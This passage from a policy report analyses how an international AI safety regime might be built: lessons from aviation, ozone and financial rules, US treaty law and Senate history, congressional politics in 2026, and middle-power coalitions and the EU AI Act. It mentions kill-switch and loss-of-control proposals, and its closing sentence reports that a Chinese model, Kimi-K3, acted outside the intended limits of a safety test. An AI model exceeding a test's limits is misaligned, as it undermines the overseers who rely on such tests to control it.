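*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes how ICAO and its maritime counterpart combine standards, oversight, investigations and audits, but concludes that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions. One reason is that aviation, ozone and financial rules followed harm people could see, while the worst harms people fear from AI have not happened. Passengers had died, satellites had mapped the ozone hole, and drug traffickers were visibly rich.

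The science behind the Montreal Protocol, however, was less settled than people often remember. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the protocol's success partly to clear scientific consensus and available alternatives, but governments signed it two weeks before researchers announced strong evidence that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole, and industry did not yet have substitutes for many uses. Negotiators acted on a serious warning and left room to tighten or relax the limits later. Governments could do the same with AI, but they lack a likely substitute like the different chemical DuPont could sell for the same refrigerator. Nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligence that would reliably do what people intend.

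AI also lacks agreed measures of safety. Aviation regulators can count deaths per flight, and governments can report CFC use in tonnes, but no comparable figure shows how safe an AI model is. Rules against financial crime have the same problem. GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), from a coalition of public bodies, companies and campaigners, puts spending on compliance at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while authorities confiscate little and nobody measures how much crime the system prevents. Without good measures, an AI regime could become as expensive and as hard to judge.

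Military rivalry rarely hindered these three regimes. The Chicago Convention excludes military aircraft, and better refrigerants offered little military advantage. AI companies sell the same general models to hospitals and armed forces, so excluding military uses from an AI agreement would be much harder.

### Market access without agreement on the danger

Governments and companies may follow a rule to keep access to a market, even if they don't share the fear behind it. South Korea joined the Montreal Protocol largely to keep selling its products, and a Mexican airline wants its government to pass the FAA's assessment whatever it thinks of the FAA. China already uses this kind of pressure on AI companies. According to an analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, every company in the Chinese AI market has had to meet state standards on content and security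 to enter. Ho and colleagues raised the possibility that countries with inadequate AI rules might one day lose access to powerful models.

Trade is better at sustaining an agreement than at starting one. In the two-state example, suppose that joining an AI pact brings each state trade worth 15 points, which it loses if inspectors catch it moving fast. When each state would lose 100 points in a disaster, a state gains 10 points by moving fast while its rival is careful, so the threat of losing the trade deters it if the chance of detection is above two thirds. But if the rival is already moving fast, a state loses 32.5 points by being careful, which is more than the trade can offset even if detection is certain.

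The Montreal Protocol did not take effect until at least 11 countries, representing two thirds of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, had ratified it, so no country had to make the cuts alone. Most AI compute is in the United States, so a similar clause based on compute would let the US government decide whether an AI treaty took effect.

Market pressure also works only if someone can refuse access. An airline must land somewhere, and a bank needs other banks to make foreign payments. A closed AI model needs customers and data centres, and governments can restrict its access to both. Open-weight models are harder to exclude because anyone can copy the file, though a government could still stop large companies and public bodies from using them. Chips are the strongest control point, but the United States already withholds many of the best ones from China, so it has less left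 to withhold. It could offer more chips in return for compliance, but this would reduce its lead.

Heavy-handed restrictions on access encourage others to find alternatives. After the US Commerce Department banned exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026 and then reversed the ban, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. A Japanese laboratory advertised its own model as free from the risk of export controls, according to a separate Lawfare article. Buyers of CFCs or banking services could not switch to other suppliers so quickly, because nearly all the large markets were inside the regime.

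Countries also need to know how to regain access. A government can leave FATF's grey list by completing a published action plan, and an airline can return to Europe once it and its regulator meet the standards. The Biden administration's diffusion rule offered no comparable reward for safer AI. It gave only 18 close allies unrestricted access to chips, and Wilson Center's *America's AI Strategy* (2025) objected that this alienated NATO members such as Poland and Greece. Carnegie Endowment (2025) still favoured country tiers, with better terms for partners such as India, Israel and Poland and more use of chips as a bargaining tool. Washington could use chip access to make AI safer abroad by letting countries move up a tier if they test frontier models properly and report incidents on time.

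## What it takes to bring the United States in and keep it in

The United States can join an international agreement on AI in four legal forms. Some need far more approval in Washington than others, but even the form that needs the most does little to stop a later president from withdrawing. None is sure to bind American companies unless Congress also passes a law.

### Four legal routes

| Form | Who must approve it | What it binds | How a later president can leave |
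|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators present, then the president | The country, under international law | Usually by giving the notice the treaty requires, without asking the Senate |
| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in each house, and the president | The country, and companies if the approving law covers them | By giving notice, though the law remains until Congress repeals it |
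| President's own agreement | The president | The country, within powers the president already has | By giving notice |
| Political commitment | The president or another official | Nobody, in law | At once |

A treaty takes longest. The president's negotiators agree on a text, the president sends it to the Senate, and the Foreign Relations Committee holds hearings before the full Senate votes. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide written for Congress, explains that the Senate can attach conditions to its consent. One kind, a reservation, changes what the United States has agreed to do, so the other side has to accept it too. The president then decides whether to ratify the treaty, and can do so only by accepting the Senate's conditions.

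The second and third forms are both executive agreements. According to the law-book chapter *Executive Agreements and Political Commitments*, Congress can approve such an agreement after the negotiations or authorise it beforehand. A simple majority is enough, although ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes. Congress approved the SALT I limits on missile launchers this way in 1972. Congress could authorise an AI agreement in advance but could not make the president negotiate one.

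Presidents can make narrower agreements on their own authority, such as the Incidents at Sea Agreement. But under a 1961 law, they need a treaty or an act of Congress to commit the country to limiting its armed forces or armaments. Nobody has settled whether a general AI model that both hospitals and the army use counts as an armament.

The texts that the United States and China published in September 2026 look like political commitments. Such commitments can carry moral and political weight, as Mulligan notes, but they are easy to abandon. The Obama administration treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment. During the negotiations, Senator Tom Cotton and 46 other Republicans warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke the deal immediately. President Trump withdrew the United States from it in May 2018.

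### Compelling private laboratories

Some treaties bind the United States internationally but can't be enforced in its courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. Lawyers call these treaties "non-self-executing". In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court considered an international court's ruling that the United States had to review the convictions of certain Mexican prisoners, because the police had not told them that they could contact their consulate. President George W. Bush had instructed state courts to comply. The justices held that neither the treaties behind the ruling nor the president's instruction bound Texas without a law from Congress, and Texas executed Medellín, one of the prisoners. An AI company could make the same argument if a president ordered it to admit inspectors under a treaty that Congress had not put into law.

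After the Senate vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress took 18 months to pass the law needed to carry it out. The 1998 act made it a crime for private citizens to break the ban, required companies to file reports, and set out how officials could get a warrant if an owner refused to let inspectors in. It also let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. A law for frontier AI would need similar provisions, plus protection for model weights. If Congress kept the national-security exception, China would surely want one too.

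Some of the US government's existing powers would help. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The Commerce Department can also use export controls to keep a model from foreign customers, as it did with Fable 5 in 2026. But neither power clearly lets the government cap training inside the United States or open a private data centre to foreign officials.

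Congress can undo what it enacts. It can also pass a law that overrides a treaty in American courts, but the United States would still be in breach of its promise to other governments, according to the American Society of International Law's page *Treaties as Binding International Obligation*.

### What the Senate has accepted and refused

| Agreement or resolution | Vote | Date | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
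| Treaty of Versailles, including the League of Nations | 49–35, seven votes short | 19 March 1920 | Senators wanted Congress to keep control over going to war, and President Wilson refused their reservations |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 83–15 | 13 March 1969 | It restricted other countries and let the United States keep its weapons |
| Montreal Protocol | 83–0 | 14 March 1988 | The expected benefits far exceeded the costs, and the main producer was in favour |
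| Chemical Weapons Convention | 74–26 | 24 April 1997 | American law already required the destruction of the stockpile, and chemical companies wanted to protect their exports |
| Byrd–Hagel resolution on climate | 95–0 | 25 July 1997 | Senators opposed limits that exempted China and other developing countries, or that would seriously harm the economy |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 48–51 | 13 October 1999 | Opponents doubted that inspectors could detect small tests and that American warheads would stay reliable without testing |

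The United States stayed out of the League of Nations partly because President Wilson urged Democrats to vote against the treaty with reservations, and enough of them did to defeat it. President Clinton was more flexible over the Chemical Weapons Convention. He won approval from a Republican Senate five days before the convention took effect by accepting 28 conditions, one of which stops inspectors from taking samples to laboratories abroad.

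The Byrd–Hagel resolution had no legal force, but Clinton's negotiators knew from it what the Senate would reject. Five months later they still agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, which set no emissions limits for China or India, and Clinton never sent it to the Senate.

The Senate has been most willing to approve treaties that mainly restrained other countries, or that required what the United States had already decided to do. The test ban treaty is an exception, because the Senate rejected it even though the country had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. Opponents did not want to make the halt in testing permanent. Republican leaders also held the vote less than two weeks after scheduling it, even though 62 senators had asked for a delay when defeat looked certain.

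On this record, a duty to test models in ways that American companies already do would have a reasonable chance of U.S. acceptance if it applied equally to China. The MIRI draft would be much less likely to win acceptance, because China's veto would raise the same objections as the League of Nations did, and the weak checks on small computing clusters would raise the same objections as the nuclear test ban did.

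### Leaving, and what a promise is then worth

The Senate approved the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty by 93 to 5 in 1988, but presidents later withdrew the United States from both. In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of leaving the ABM Treaty because he wanted defences against missiles from states such as North Korea. President Donald Trump gave notice on the INF Treaty in February 2019. When President Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, senators sued, but the Supreme Court declined in 1979 to decide the case. In practice, presidents have been free to leave treaties on their own.

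President Obama brought the United States into the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without submitting it to the Senate. Trump withdrew in November 2020, Biden rejoined three months later, and Trump withdrew again in January 2026. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that an American promise made without Senate approval lasts only until the other party wins the presidency.

The two-state example roughly shows how that affects an AI agreement. Suppose Chinese officials think each presidential election has an even chance of ending the deal. The deal then has a 50 per cent chance of surviving one election and a 25 per cent chance of surviving two. If each state would lose 400 points in a disaster, it makes sense for one to be careful when the chance that the other will be careful is above about 26 per cent. The deal is therefore worth joining for one election but not quite for two.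 If each would lose 200 points, the threshold rises to 73 per cent, and the deal isn't worth joining even for one election.

An American exit would be less of a problem if China could see it coming and respond. All three agreements allowed withdrawal with notice, and six months would be enough for a country to restart training it had paused, but not to rebuild data centres it had dismantled. Russia's record on New START shows that the United States is not the only unreliable partner. One country's departure can also lead others to drop their commitments. Russia declared itself free of START II, an agreement to cut warheads further that had never taken effect, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty. However, no country followed the United States out of the Paris agreement in 2020.

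Congress can make it harder for the United States to leave an agreement. In December 2023 it barred presidents from withdrawing from NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, although no court has tested whether the ban is constitutional. An AI agreement approved by both houses could include a similar clause. The MIRI draft goes much further and would require a state that withdraws to give up its large chip clusters. That would make an American promise more believable to the Chinese government, but it would give senators a strong reason to vote against the agreement.

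### Negotiating with Beijing and Washington at once

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described this kind of problem as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with a foreign government at one table and with groups at home at another. He used the term "win-set" for all the deals that would get the necessary approval at home. Two countries can reach an agreement only where their win-sets overlap.

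The approval rule affects the size of the win-set, the range of deals that could win domestic approval. Suppose inspections are rated from 0 (none) to 10 (unlimited access), and China will accept no more than 6. American senators fear Chinese cheating, so each will support a deal only if its inspections are strict enough. Suppose 51 senators would accept a rating of 4, 60 would accept 5, and the 67th holds out for 7. An agreement approved by Congress, which needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, could work at 5 or 6. A treaty needs 67 votes if all senators vote, so it would fail at any rating China would accept, even though most senators would prefer a treaty at 5 or 6 to nothing.

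A small win-set can help a negotiator. An American president could truthfully tell China that anything below 5 would fail in the Senate, and so get stricter inspections than China would otherwise offer. But if the win-set is too small, it may not overlap with China's at all. Putnam also distinguished a leader who breaks a promise on purpose from one who makes it sincerely and then cannot get it approved, as happened to Wilson, and foreign governments have to allow for both.

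Leaders can win domestic approval for more agreements by giving reluctant groups something they want. To win Republican votes for New START in 2010, Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and plants that maintain nuclear weapons. Looser limits on chip exports could serve the same purpose in an AI deal. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could verify how foreign customers use American chips, the United States might replace sweeping export bans with narrower ones, and chip companies would earn more. Nvidia would then have a reason to support inspections. But narrower bans would alienate the senators who most want to keep chips from China.

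### Who could block a deal in late 2026

The Treasury handles the dialogue with China, while the Commerce Department and the White House science office compete for influence over AI policy. Curi reports that Commerce oversees export controls and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. A negotiator could therefore promise something that only a rival department can deliver.

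Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates for majority leader that the party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). With 56 seats and no defections, Democrats would need four Republicans to end debate on a bill and eleven to approve a treaty. Hickenlooper asked for a plan on the new leader's first day and wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement.

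Congress already has many proposals. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) and Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026) describe most of those in the table. The last column is a judgement about how each could support an international agreement.

| Proposal | Main content | Use in an international agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan bill | Large developers publish safety frameworks; the bill blocks state laws on AI development for three years | Declarations that outsiders could compare with a company's conduct |
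| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department tests advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control | Test methods to share with other countries |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Powerful models need a "kill switch", and the Department of Homeland Security can order shutdowns | Enforcement against an American developer |
| Sanders's proposals | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | The American half of a treaty like MIRI's |
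| Van Hollen's plan | Mandatory independent evaluation, liability for developers and stronger export controls | A legal right of access for evaluators |

Three of the proposals have sponsors from both parties, but lawmakers disagree even within their own parties (Touchberry, *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, 2026). Democrats have been split since at least June between compromise with Republicans and sweeping rules, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Any bill that has not passed by 3 January lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again.

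The armed forces could accept some promises easily. Pentagon policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012, so a general pledge on human involvement would change little. Inspectors in classified data centres would be harder for them to accept, and senators listen to military opinion. Six former defence secretaries opposed the nuclear test ban in 1999. In 1963 the military chiefs supported a partial ban after President Kennedy promised to continue underground tests and maintain strong weapons laboratories.

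Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reported in September that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften limits on chip exports to China in the annual defence bill. The dispute grew in November, when Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive under pressure from Trump. Huang had resigned after revelations about his private life that many lawmakers treated as a security matter. BNN Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026), a Reuters report, describes anger in both parties and quotes Cotton, now chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, on smuggling and remote access to chips. The Republicans who objected will defy Trump over AI, but their motive is distrust of China. They might back strict inspections and would probably oppose any deal that sent China more chips.

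The AI companies do not agree with each other either. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by Greg Brockman of OpenAI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. Some critics on the left distrust the companies that ask for restraint. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a slowdown because they are spending investors' money so fast, and that the government should use existing laws.

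U.S. states cannot make treaties, but their laws already apply to the companies a treaty would have to cover. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further, requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on such laws. A self-executing treaty overrides state law, so an international standard weaker than the one in Illinois could revive the dispute over blocking state laws.

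### Why public concern has not become law

Most Americans want more caution on AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64 per cent of adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent think AI is developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. In one, a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac finding that 91 per cent want safety guardrails.

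Part of the explanation is that people can agree on wanting guardrails without agreeing on which ones. A voter who wants them might be satisfied with Trump's voluntary accord or might want superintelligence banned. The poll questions also don't mention foreign inspectors or a treaty with China, and support could fall if they did. Even clear support for a treaty may not be enough. In 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty, although polls found that roughly four in five Americans favoured it.

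The congressional leaders who control the timetable were also opposed or unhurried. In September 2026 Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves, and John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no proposal ready for a vote, Roll Call reported. None of the three Senate bills covered in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) had a date for a vote, though Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for one on their bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The only measure that could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one on electricity costs, according to *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026).

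Disagreement over state laws has made compromise harder. Industry and many Republicans want a single federal standard to replace them. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes replacing them with something weaker. The Obernolte–Trahan bill has lost support among safety campaigners because of its three-year block on state laws.

Fear of falling behind China also makes it harder to bring the United States in. Johnson said that under a moratorium the United States would lose its "edge to China". Baker and colleagues describe technology lobbyists making the same case to Congress in 2024, and senior members of both parties then turned against prominent safety proposals. The Chinese government also retreated from stricter proposals, amid arguments at home that falling behind was the greatest threat to security. An international agreement would weaken the argument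 about falling behind in both countries, but politicians who accept that argument are unlikely to start negotiating one.

It is too early to conclude that voters have no influence. Bernie Sanders told CNN that AI had become a major issue across the country in the midterm campaign, and the newly elected Congress has not yet met. Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the incoming majority as arguing that AI's rapid growth demands action.

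### What could change the American position

A serious incident might bring the United States into international cooperation on AI safety. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that brought rivals together. The Senate approved the partial test ban by 80 votes to 19 eleven months after the missile crisis, and the UN Security Council ordered every state to act against terrorist financing 17 days after the 2001 attacks. But three months after those attacks, President George W. Bush also announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, citing the danger that terrorists or their backers might get missiles. An AI disaster that investigators traced to a Chinese model could likewise lead to sanctions instead of talks. The break-ins of 2026 changed what politicians talked about but didn't lead to a federal law, which suggests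 that the shock would have to be much worse, and nobody should plan on waiting for one.

Reciprocal steps by China would answer the objection in the Byrd–Hagel resolution that restraint would bind only one side. If Beijing let foreign evaluators examine a leading model before release, an American president could no longer make that objection. This would matter most to Republicans who distrust China but also fear AI. It would do little to persuade anyone who thinks the danger is a hoax.

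Domestic rules are the most promising way to bring the United States into a treaty, because they change what companies want. In December 2020 Trump signed a law to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that had replaced CFCs. American manufacturers were developing substitutes and wanted other countries to make the same switch. In September 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27 to approve the Kigali Amendment, which set international limits on the same chemicals. Twenty-one Republicans voted in favour, and the Senate added a declaration that China should not count as a developing country. A federal law requiring independent evaluation of frontier models could have a similar effect, since American developers that already had to meet the standard would gain from a treaty that imposed it on their Chinese competitors.

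The obstacle is getting the president's signature. Congress can override a veto only with two thirds of each house, the same fraction of the Senate that a treaty needs. It has overridden Trump once, on 1 January 2021, over the annual defence bill. Members of both parties find that bill hard to abandon, and they are already using it to contest chip exports, so AI testing rules might be passed as part of it too. Trump could also change his mind. He agreed to the incident channel despite his reluctance, and a president whom the right trusts on China may find it easier to get a deal through the Senate than a Democrat would.

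A new president takes office in January 2029. A president who favoured common rules could make a political commitment on the first day, but it would be as easy to reverse as membership of the Paris agreement. It would be surer to start with an agreement approved by both houses of Congress, pass the law that binds the companies at the same time, and restrict withdrawal. Other governments would still have to wait two years or more, and the models they want to regulate will have changed many times by then.

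## Whether a regime could work without the United States

Other governments don't have to wait for a new American president. The Call for Control began without the United States or China, and a similar group could write binding rules. Many people doubt that this would achieve much. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) questioned whether global rules could be effective without those two countries. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails, but only if both countries take part.

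Doubts about a regime without the United States are justified for some rules but not for others. Without US agreement, a group of countries could require its own hospitals and ministries to buy only tested models, but it could not send inspectors to a data centre in Texas. Three treaties that went ahead without the great powers show how far rules for members can also affect outsiders.

### Landmines, war crimes and nuclear weapons

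The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids members to use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines. Canada invited willing governments to write it after talks that required consensus stalled. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, although the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined.

The United States nevertheless behaved much like a member for years. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that it made no new mines, used mines only in a single incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. It also gave more money for clearing mines than any other country. The treaty can't be the only reason for this restraint, because Congress had already stopped exports in 1992. Later governments were also not obliged to continue it, and in December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary,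 rescinded the limits on where American forces may lay mines.

The actions of a country outside the treaty also drove members away. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, and MAG, a mine-clearance charity, expected Finland and Poland to follow by late February. All five cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a country leave during a war. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020. Much of the harm was in Myanmar and Syria, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Neither country had joined the treaty.

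The International Criminal Court (ICC) has gone further in exercising authority over non-members, and has faced consequences for doing so. It tries individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. It has about 125 member states, but the United States, China and Russia are not among them. The court can prosecute a non-member's citizens for crimes committed on a member's territory. President Putin stayed away from a 2023 summit in South Africa for this reason, because South Africa would have had a duty to arrest him. Mongolia had the same duty when he visited in 2024, but did not arrest him.

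Successive American governments have objected to the International Criminal Court's claim to jurisdiction over citizens of non-members, and the Trump administration is trying to destroy the court. Its sanctions bar court officials from entering the United States and cut them off from basic financial services (Associated Press, in Newsday). In August 2026 the U.S. State Department added the court's president, a Japanese judge, to the sanctions list (*Advancing the United States' Campaign to Address the Threat*, 2026). In September Trump called on every member to leave, and Anderson (2026), in *The US campaign against the ICC is heating up*, notes that some recently had. On 9 October the government imposed sanctions on the court itself (CBS News, *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court*, 2026). The European Union and Japan have defended the court (Inayatullah, *ICC slams US sanctions on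 court as 'flagrant attack'*, 2026), but their support has not stopped the sanctions.

An AI inspectorate would be vulnerable to the same treatment, since its staff would probably need American banks, software and cloud services. The mine ban provoked no comparable campaign, partly because it gave no one power over American soldiers. A coalition would therefore run less risk by regulating what companies sell in its own markets than by trying to punish them for what they do in California.

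The nuclear weapons ban is the least encouraging of these precedents. In 2017, 122 states voted for the treaty, which, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, forbids every member to have nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined. The treaty's text, in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), provides for an international authority to verify that a member has irreversibly ended its weapons programme, but no member has such a programme. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, did not even send an observer to the treaty's 2025 meeting, despite strong pressure at home, according to Arms Control Today. The news agency IPS reported that governments scarcely acknowledged the ban at the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

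The ban may still have influenced public opinion and some investors, though the effect is hard to measure. A ban on superintelligence signed only by countries with no frontier developer would start from much the same position. Its members would have no frontier development to stop, and companies in other countries could continue theirs.

### What other states could withhold

An AI coalition could have leverage that supporters of the nuclear ban lacked, because American developers depend on foreign suppliers and customers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power alone can match the United States or China, but that together they can keep some control over their technology. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, wants them to build small partnerships around complementary strengths. The table gives rough estimates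 of how soon each kind of pressure would affect a developer.

| Source of leverage | Who controls it | How soon it would bite | What limits its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment and chemicals | The Dutch and Japanese governments, through export licences | A year or more for new machines; months for servicing and chemicals | American parts in the machines, and reliance on American defence |
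| AI chips and memory | Taiwan and South Korea | Months | American arms and troops, and the loss of their main customers |
| The European market | The European Commission, under the AI Act | Months, or longer if a company goes to court | Threats of tariffs, and dependence on American technology |
| Data-centre sites | Host countries such as Norway, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates | Days, if the host cuts the power | Most compute is in the United States, which also licenses chip exports |
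| Skilled people | The people themselves; governments can offer jobs and visas | Years | American pay and computing power |

A paper from Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends that middle powers become indispensable in one part of the supply chain, and gives the Dutch company ASML as an example. But ASML sells its machines to chipmakers rather than to AI companies such as OpenAI, so to slow American AI, the Dutch government would have to cut off TSMC in Taiwan, which would also deprive Europe of chips. Existing machines would keep running until they needed parts or repairs. The United States could retaliate quickly, because an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for the most advanced machines. So far the Netherlands has used this power under American pressure, to keep ASML's most advanced machines from China since 2019.

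Suppliers can lose customers when they restrict exports. In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea, Japan tightened export controls on three materials used to make chips and screens. South Korean companies found other sources, including a Japanese-owned plant in Belgium, and kept their factories running. The South Korean government then paid for domestic substitutes.

A halt in Taiwanese and South Korean chip exports would hurt developers most. If American compute doubles every nine months, a year without new chips would leave the United States with about 40 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have had. But Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, and South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops. Neither government is likely to risk that protection over AI rules. They could more plausibly ask buyers to register where their chips go, which would help inspectors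 without depriving anyone of chips.

Host countries can act fastest but would achieve little. Epoch AI estimates that only 18 per cent of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China. If American companies used all of it and lost access overnight, their total compute would fall by a fifth, and at the current rate of growth they would replace the loss in about three months. Britain has an unusual advantage in skilled people because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. Parliament could regulate the research done there, although Google could move some of it abroad.

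Nearly all of these measures raise fears of American retaliation. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), Gideon Rachman argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make them more so. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, says that Washington treats allies mainly as "export destinations". It argues that Europe's many important AI suppliers would have more influence if EU governments agreed on export controls.

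### How far the EU's AI Act reaches

The AI Act already binds American companies without the US government's consent. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers of models above the Act's threshold for systemic risk must test the models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

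OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU AI Act's voluntary code of practice in 2025, but Meta refused. The code gives developers a recognised way to comply with the Act. The three companies' signatures are better evidence for starting a regime without the United States than anything in the record of the nuclear ban, because a developer that tests a model thoroughly for Europe has also tested it for everyone else.

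Companies can also avoid the Act. It doesn't cover a model trained and used only in the United States. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU, complaining that European regulation was unpredictable. Or a company can release a model elsewhere first. Suppose a new model would earn $1 billion a month worldwide, 20 per cent of it in the EU, and that EU rules required three months of independent testing before release. Waiting everywhere would cost the company $3 billion, while waiting only in Europe would cost $600 million. The company would wait only in Europe, and any danger that crosses borders would reach Europe anyway.

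Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, asks every country to license AI companies and exclude those that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A coalition could make exclusion more powerful by applying it to companies that release an untested model anywhere. Suppose the penalty were a 12-month ban from members' markets, and complying meant waiting three months to release. A company that earned over a quarter of its revenue in those markets would lose more by releasing early than by waiting. In this example, the EU alone would be too small, but the EU, Britain, Japan and Canada together might be large enough.

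Such a rule would try to control what American companies do at home, so it would probably provoke the American government. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. That December his administration barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, from the United States over the EU's rules for online content. The Commission might win in court and still decide not to enforce the law in full, for fear of American retaliation.

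### A coalition first, with the United States later

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* sets out the most developed plan for starting a regime without either superpower. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. They would agree in advance on penalties for dangerous research, rising from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation, and would impose them together so that no single country suffered all the retaliation. In extreme cases, members would treat such research as equivalent to an armed attack and could claim a right of self-defence. The plan could use the monitoring rules in MIRI's draft treaty.

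The agreement would take effect once members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia easily meet the first condition, with more than a quarter of world output, but they have only about 9 per cent of the population. To meet the second, they would need India, or several other large countries such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. A group could meet both conditions without the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan or South Korea, but it would then have very little leverage over chips.

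The plan's supporters say it depends critically on timing. If a superpower came to believe that superintelligence was close and would bring total victory, it might accept even complete isolation. The main deterrent left would then be the self-defence clause, but few middle powers could credibly threaten the United States or China with force. The plan also needs its members to stay in while Washington offers some of them better terms to leave.

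The United States does not always join a successful coalition later. President Reagan refused to sign the Law of the Sea Convention in 1982, largely because of its rules on deep-sea mining. Other governments changed those rules in 1994 and President Clinton signed the new version, but the Senate has never approved it. The United States follows most of the convention anyway. It might also follow an AI coalition's rules without joining if they required tests that companies already carry out, but the coalition could not count on this for limits on training.

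### A US–China deal first, with others joining

Scher and colleagues would put only the United States and China in charge at first, so that the agreement can respond quickly. They expect to add states with special power over AI development later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began in a similar way. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference, and other countries then secured the treaty's promise of disarmament talks. France and China did not join until 1992.

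This order would put most of the world's compute under the rules at once, but it requires both governments to want a deal. In September 2026, the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* advised low expectations because the two countries have different priorities, politics and business models, though it said talks could lay a foundation for later. Both have a reason to talk, since Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has also acted outside the intended limits of a safety test.

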